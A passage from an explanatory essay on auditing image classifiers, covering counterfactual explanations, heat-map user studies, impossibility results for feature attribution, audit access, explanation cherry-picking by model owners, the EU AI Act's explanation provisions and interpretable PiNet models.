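Suppose a classifier relies on a copyright tag to recognise smiling faces. SCE might remove the tag and leave the smile. The teacher sees that the person is still smiling, and the classifier gains a training example of a smile without a tag. The teacher has to know what a smile is, but doesn't have to suspect the tag in advance.

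Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets with a strong false cue. They averaged the accuracy over four groups, which are the two classes with and without the cue, so a classifier that relied only on the cue would score about 50%:

| Task | False cue | Before | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
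| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Growth stage of rat follicles | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The other methods used information about which group each training image belonged to. CFKD did not need this information and still came first in four of the five tasks.

However, the teacher in most of these experiments was another network, trained on data without the artificial link between cue and class. CFKD also improved classifiers whose training data had no such link, so part of the gain probably came from copying a better network. Only one test, on the squares, used a human teacher, and it had a weaker false cue and a single round of retraining. The human's answers improved the classifier, though less than the network's did, while random answers reduced it to chance. This is evidence that a person can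 use the edits, but the pictures were very simple.

The quality of the edits also matters. With ACE or DiME in place of SCE, CFKD did not improve the classifier for squares. On the tissue slides, none of ACE, DiME or FastDiME helped.

Some false cues may be hard to notice even in a good edit. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) therefore runs each edited image through several other classifiers. If an edit meant to change one facial feature also changes the output of a classifier for another, the original classifier may be confusing the two. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) checks counterfactual images against a planted cue, a black dot in the centre of 90% of the chest X-rays from sick patients. Researchers know which cue they planted, but a user in a hospital would not know to look for a dot.

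### False cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that user's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers to judge age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. For some classifiers, they added a cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if no cue moved more than 10%.

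They tested four gradient-based heat maps: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They also tested TCAV, which measures sensitivity to a concept that the user names, and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected an output. None of these methods can work with queries alone, and none produces a sufficient pixel set or a counterfactual image.

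To score the heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. These are two of the results for the hand X-rays with the hospital tag:

| Maps compared | Plain gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed classifier on a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal classifier on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
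| Flawed and normal classifiers on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the classifier relied on it. But they also marked it, only somewhat less clearly, when the classifier ignored it, so a user could wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on the tag. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

The last row represents a user who does not suspect the tag and looks only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user to the flaw. The Guided Backprop maps clearly support this conclusion, because they looked much alike for the two classifiers. The plain-gradient maps were only weakly similar by the paper's rule of thumb, so the flaw did change them. But a user normally has no flawless copy of the classifier for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that is not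 in the image.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible false cues and others did not. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Normal, warning | Flawed, warning |
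|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who were given both TCAV explanations and a warning tended to reject the flawed classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning.

That is a fair reading if success means rejecting the flawed classifier, but the explanations may still have raised some doubt about it. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed classifier a median rating one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw no explanation gave both the same median rating. A one-point difference is weak evidence, though, since people who had a warning but no explanation rated the flawed classifier one point higher than the normal one.

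*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation on this task. But a person might not notice a difference between explanations that a program can measure.

The same experiment would suit sufficient pixel sets and counterfactual images, but none of the studies described here ran it. CFKD's test with a human teacher comes closest, although it measured the retrained classifier's accuracy, not whether the teacher had discovered the cue.

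The two kinds of explanation might well give different results. A sufficient pixel set contains only pixels from the image being explained, so it shares the heat maps' weakness on images without the tag. A counterfactual image could add a tag to an untagged X-ray and so reveal a cue the user had never thought of. This would work only if the generator had learned to draw tags and the search selected a tag over other changes.

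### Performance, trust and satisfaction

The most useful of the other user studies set tasks with right and wrong answers, such as predicting a classifier's output. Adebayo and colleagues summarise two. In a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, heat maps from the method LRP improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited help in predicting its output on new images. In a 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, heat maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

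Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) recruited 200 people from 21 countries and showed each of them 31 heat maps of photographs with at least two objects. Participants had to say which object, if any, each map was meant to explain. This measures whether people can read a heat map, but someone could read every map correctly and still not know which of the classifier's labels were wrong.

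Many studies ask people only for their opinions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision looked at heat maps from three versions of a network. They rated how far they agreed that each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked the relevant parts of a painting, such as a convex mirror, and then ranked seven heat maps of it, which measures how plausible the maps seem.

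*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) showed people a digit classifier's mistakes, with or without similar examples as an explanation, and found that the examples influenced how correct the mistakes seemed. Trust ratings are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report them separately for right and wrong labels. An explanation that raises trust in both equally makes people more confident but no better at catching errors.

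## What can an auditor not establish from such explanations?

Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", and an auditor finds a sufficient pixel set covering part of the left lung. Even if the explanation is faithful, the auditor has learned only how the classifier labels this X-ray when the other pixels are masked. An audit usually has to establish more than that, for example how the classifier treats other X-rays and whether it has faults that this one does not reveal.

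### From one image to the next

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define when an explanation tells a user something about a model. They start with all the functions the model might be, given what the user already knows. The model's output for one input rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of output on a random sample of other inputs. If they can still produce every pattern they could before, the user has learned nothing certain about how the model treats those inputs.

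By this standard, an ordinary counterfactual is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function. It gives the label of one more input, but a continuous function can match that label and still take any values on the rest of the sample. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of ordinary counterfactuals is still uninformative. The closest possible counterfactual is informative, because every input nearer to the original must keep the original label, but practical methods search for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

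Their proofs cover tabular data, but the argument seems to extend to sufficient pixel sets, which also show the classifier's label at a single point, the masked image. An auditor may learn little about the next photograph even from a formal guarantee. An abductive explanation guarantees the label for every image with the same values at certain pixels, but two photographs will hardly ever match exactly at a hundred pixels.

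This standard is very strict because it requires certainty and allows for almost any model. An auditor can learn more by sampling. Suppose the auditor masks the hospital's tag in 300 randomly chosen X-rays and no label changes. If masking the tag changed the label for 1% of the hospital's X-rays, this would happen less than 5% of the time. The conclusion comes from testing the same change on many images, and it applies only to X-rays from the same source. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their theory to future work, and they accept that explanations can be useful for debugging.

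*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that are also meant to hold for other inputs. Each gives a region around an input and a simple rule that should match the classifier there. The auditor receives random inputs with their labels and explanations, and estimates how often the rules fail. The number of inputs the auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the data in the smallest region. If a region contains one image in a million, the auditor needs about a million images to expect one other image inside it.

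Such regions can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple classification problem in which any linear rule either fails on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 11 features, that is at most one input in 59,049. A typical photograph has more than 150,000 features if each colour value counts as one.

They conclude that groups of users who pool their decisions and explanations can never verify the explanations. However, the auditor in their proof cannot choose the inputs, while someone with black-box access can alter copies of an image so that every query falls inside the region. Their finding is therefore a much greater obstacle for patients comparing their own results than for an auditor who can query the classifier freely.

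### When scores are no better than guessing

An auditor may want to know whether the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some methods' scores cannot reliably answer this. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, which here means that its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
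- The method is linear. If the model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.
- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range that the auditor is asking about.
- The model could have the behaviour in question inside that range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for this.

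SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose an auditor uses only their scores to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output ignores this feature here" and "the output rises with it". Let specificity be the worst-case chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the worst-case chance of accepting the second when it is true. Then:

Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

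A coin toss does just as well, with 0.5 for each.

For example, suppose a classifier's output depends only on the brightness of one patch. The brightness is 0.8 in the image and 0.2 in the baseline, and the auditor asks about changes between 0.7 and 0.9. With a single feature, completeness forces the score to equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0.2:

| Classifier | Output at 0.2 | Output at 0.7 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 0.9 | Score |
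|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

P and Q have the same score, but only Q responds to slight changes. Neither P nor R responds to slight changes, yet they have different scores. Each score correctly gives the difference from the baseline, but the auditor asked about the response to slight changes, which the scores don't measure.

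The theorem describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on three collections of small images, changing one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. On tabular data, the last three sometimes did much better. The image test was harsh because a single pixel rarely matters much, and an auditor would normally ask about something larger, such as a tag or a tumour.

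The theorem does not cover sufficient pixel sets or counterfactual images, because neither assigns scores that add up to a change in output. Even responsibility is not complete in this sense, since the regions' responsibilities in the bus example add up to 2, although the output rises only from 0 to 1.

Two classifiers can also share a sufficient set that is necessary for the output of only one of them. Querying a classifier once more, with the set masked, would show whether its output depends on that set.

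Bilodeau and colleagues draw the same practical lesson: decide what the question is, then query the model repeatedly to answer it. To test whether small changes to a feature matter, they try random changes and check whether any of them moves the output by more than a threshold ε. If the changes go up to δ, and the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the feature, n queries detect an effect with a probability of at least:

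1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

When L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% probability for one pixel. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels, and a watermark of ten pixels needs about 20,000 to reach 90%. An auditor with only black-box access also cannot be sure of L. Testing the narrower question of whether the label stays the same without the watermark takes only one query per image.

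Retraining a classifier can also make an old explanation out of date. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no full ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. The computer-checked proof assumes only that equally good models can use the features differently. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so an auditor would be wise to repeat the tests after each update.

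### What queries alone cannot show

Casper and colleagues argue that audits limited to queries are not rigorous enough. An auditor can find a fault by querying a model, but without further assumptions cannot rule out faults with any finite number of queries. The face-recognition network in the DeepCover tests misbehaved only when a small square appeared in the corner of the image, so an explanation of its output for an ordinary face would not reveal the fault. Searching for an unknown trigger is impractical even if it is only a 5 by 5 square of black and white pixels, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels allows about 1.6 trillion combinations of pattern and position.

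Casper and colleagues also object that the auditor's choice of queries biases the findings, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell whether they came from the network or from a filter around it, and gets little help in repairing a fault. They add that many black-box counterfactual methods fail to identify causes reliably.

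White-box access lets an auditor use gradients to search for failures and examine what the network represents internally. In one example, an auditor tests whether a language model responds to users' political views by checking whether those views can be read from its internal activations. The same test could show whether an X-ray network's activations contain information about which hospital a scan came from. If they don't, the network is less likely to rely on the hospital, but finding that information would not prove that the network uses it.

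Documents can reveal problems that an auditor would not suspect from either kind of test. In the stroke study, for example, an auditor with only the images might never have suspected that the sick and healthy patients came from different collections.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an audit. Queries provide concrete evidence about the system under audit, work for any type of model and show how the system would behave in use. They also carry fewer risks than stronger forms of access. The paper also discusses when an audit needs more than query access. Its position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, since the minimum may not be enough.

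One of those risks is that a model or trade secret could leak. Casper and colleagues reply that developers could run auditors' analyses on their own servers, or let auditors work in secure rooms on site, much as countries admit nuclear inspectors. Auditors could also have legal duties of confidentiality, as financial auditors do.

The case for more access is strong when the aim is to rule out hidden faults, though many of Casper and colleagues' examples concern language models. More access matters less for checking a specific claim that masking certain pixels changes the label, because one query is enough. Nor does it guarantee a useful explanation. All the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested needed more than queries, yet they did little to alert people to cues that people did not already suspect.

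### Choosing among true explanations

An explanation can be true and still serve the interests of whoever selected it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer normally wants the doctors who use it to understand it, whereas a bank that has rejected a loan applicant has an interest in giving reasons the applicant cannot contest.

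Bordt and colleagues show that a bank can choose among many explanations for the same credit decision. On a dataset of German credit records with 20 features, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. The bank can also choose the explanation method, its settings and its comparison data. Bordt and colleagues argue that no fact about a complicated model makes one of the resulting explanations the true reason.

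The owner of an image classifier can similarly choose which explanation to publish, because many photographs have several sufficient sets. For the tennis photograph, the owner could truthfully publish the set showing part of the racket and leave out the one showing only shorts. Changing the masking value or the required confidence would give the owner more explanations to choose from. Developers can also deliberately build models that mislead explanation tools.

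One remedy would be to fix the tool, masking value, confidence threshold and random seed in advance, and to publish every set the search finds. This would stop the owner from selecting an explanation afterwards, but the owner could still choose whichever of two equally accurate classifiers had the more reassuring explanations. In one of Bordt and colleagues' tests, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations for the same person.

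Bordt and colleagues conclude that the owner's explanations are redundant if an examiner can query the model, and that the examiner should ignore them and test the model directly. To look for discrimination, for example, the examiner could compare the model's decisions across groups in an independent dataset.

*XAudit* (2022) found in its experiments that every type of explanation it tested significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst-case savings varied greatly between types. But it leaves audits with approximate or incorrect explanations to future work, and an adversarial model owner may well supply incorrect ones. Explanations are therefore most useful to an auditor who produces them independently and uses them to decide what to test next.

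### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, has three provisions that bear on explanations of high-risk systems:

- Article 13, on transparency: organisations that use a system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also receive instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations.
- Article 14, on human oversight: the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override it.
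- Article 86, on individual decisions: a person can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which according to the National Law Review include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into regulated products, such as medical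 devices.

Article 86's start date is less clear. The article belongs to a different chapter of the Act, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, describes the amendment as postponing the provisions that define the legal framework for those systems. People may therefore be unable to use this right before December 2027. Article 86 also covers only systems on the Act's list of stand-alone uses, so if software in a medical device misread a patient's scan, the patient would normally have no claim.

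A sufficient pixel set or edited image could help meet Articles 13 and 14 because it can help a doctor interpret an individual label. But neither shows how accurate the classifier is or when it tends to fail, so neither could replace the information Article 13 requires. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues read the transparency rule in a draft of the Act as requiring an interpretable output, not a full account of how the system processed the data.

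An image could be at most part of the explanation given under Article 86. Suppose a border officer refuses someone entry after a face-matching system reports that their face does not match their passport photograph. A pixel set might show which part of the face was enough for that result. But Article 86 concerns the system's role in the decision, and the pixel set would not show how much weight the officer gave the result or what else the officer considered.

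The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice suggested that telling a person how different data would have changed the result might be enough to satisfy this right. An edited image gives this kind of information, but a generator may change many features at once, so the person might not learn which of them mattered. The owner could also choose which edit to show.

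### Classifiers designed to be interpretable

Bordt and colleagues argue that if society is unwilling to leave owners any discretion, it has to forbid black-box models and favour models that are interpretable or otherwise constrained. Lobet and Chiaromonte have designed such a model for images, the PiNet. One part of the network examines the image and extracts patterns, and a second part, the decoder, turns these patterns into a coefficient for every pixel. The network then multiplies each pixel's value by its coefficient and adds up the results:

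Output = a + b × (the sum of coefficient × pixel value)

Here a and b are constants that the network may learn. The network calculates its output directly from the coefficients, which serve as the explanation, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards. According to Lobet and Chiaromonte, this does not reduce the network's accuracy.

PiNets do not automatically produce good explanations. On artificial images of shapes, a version with a simple decoder was accurate, but its explanations located the shapes barely better than chance. Versions with better decoders located the shapes more reliably than Grad-CAM. When the researchers tuned the threshold for each map, however, PiNets needed additional training techniques or a combination of several networks to match Grad-CAM. Training on the correct pixels for each shape gave the best results, but doing this with real photographs would require detailed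 outlines of the objects.

Even a directly calculated explanation can omit something the network relied on. Suppose a PiNet gives the cat's pixels high coefficients only when a litter box is also visible, and gives the litter box coefficients of zero. The output is then a sum over the cat's pixels alone, and the explanation highlights only the cat. But masking the litter box would remove the label. Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise that the highlighted pixels can differ from those that determine the coefficients, and include a test for this among their criteria. An auditor would still have to mask parts of the image and query the network to find such a dependence.

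A PiNet also cannot help an auditor examine a classifier already in use, because the owner would have to replace that classifier with the PiNet. Developers, buyers and regulators are therefore the ones who can choose an interpretable design.

A less drastic option is to limit how quickly a network's output can change. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative if the user knows this limit and the counterfactual's score. Suppose a positive score means "diseased", the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and an edited scan scores 0.6. Every scan less than 0.3 away from the edited one must also be labelled "diseased". The auditor would have to trust the developer's figure for the limit or check it using the network's weights. The guaranteed region might also be too small to contain another patient's scan.
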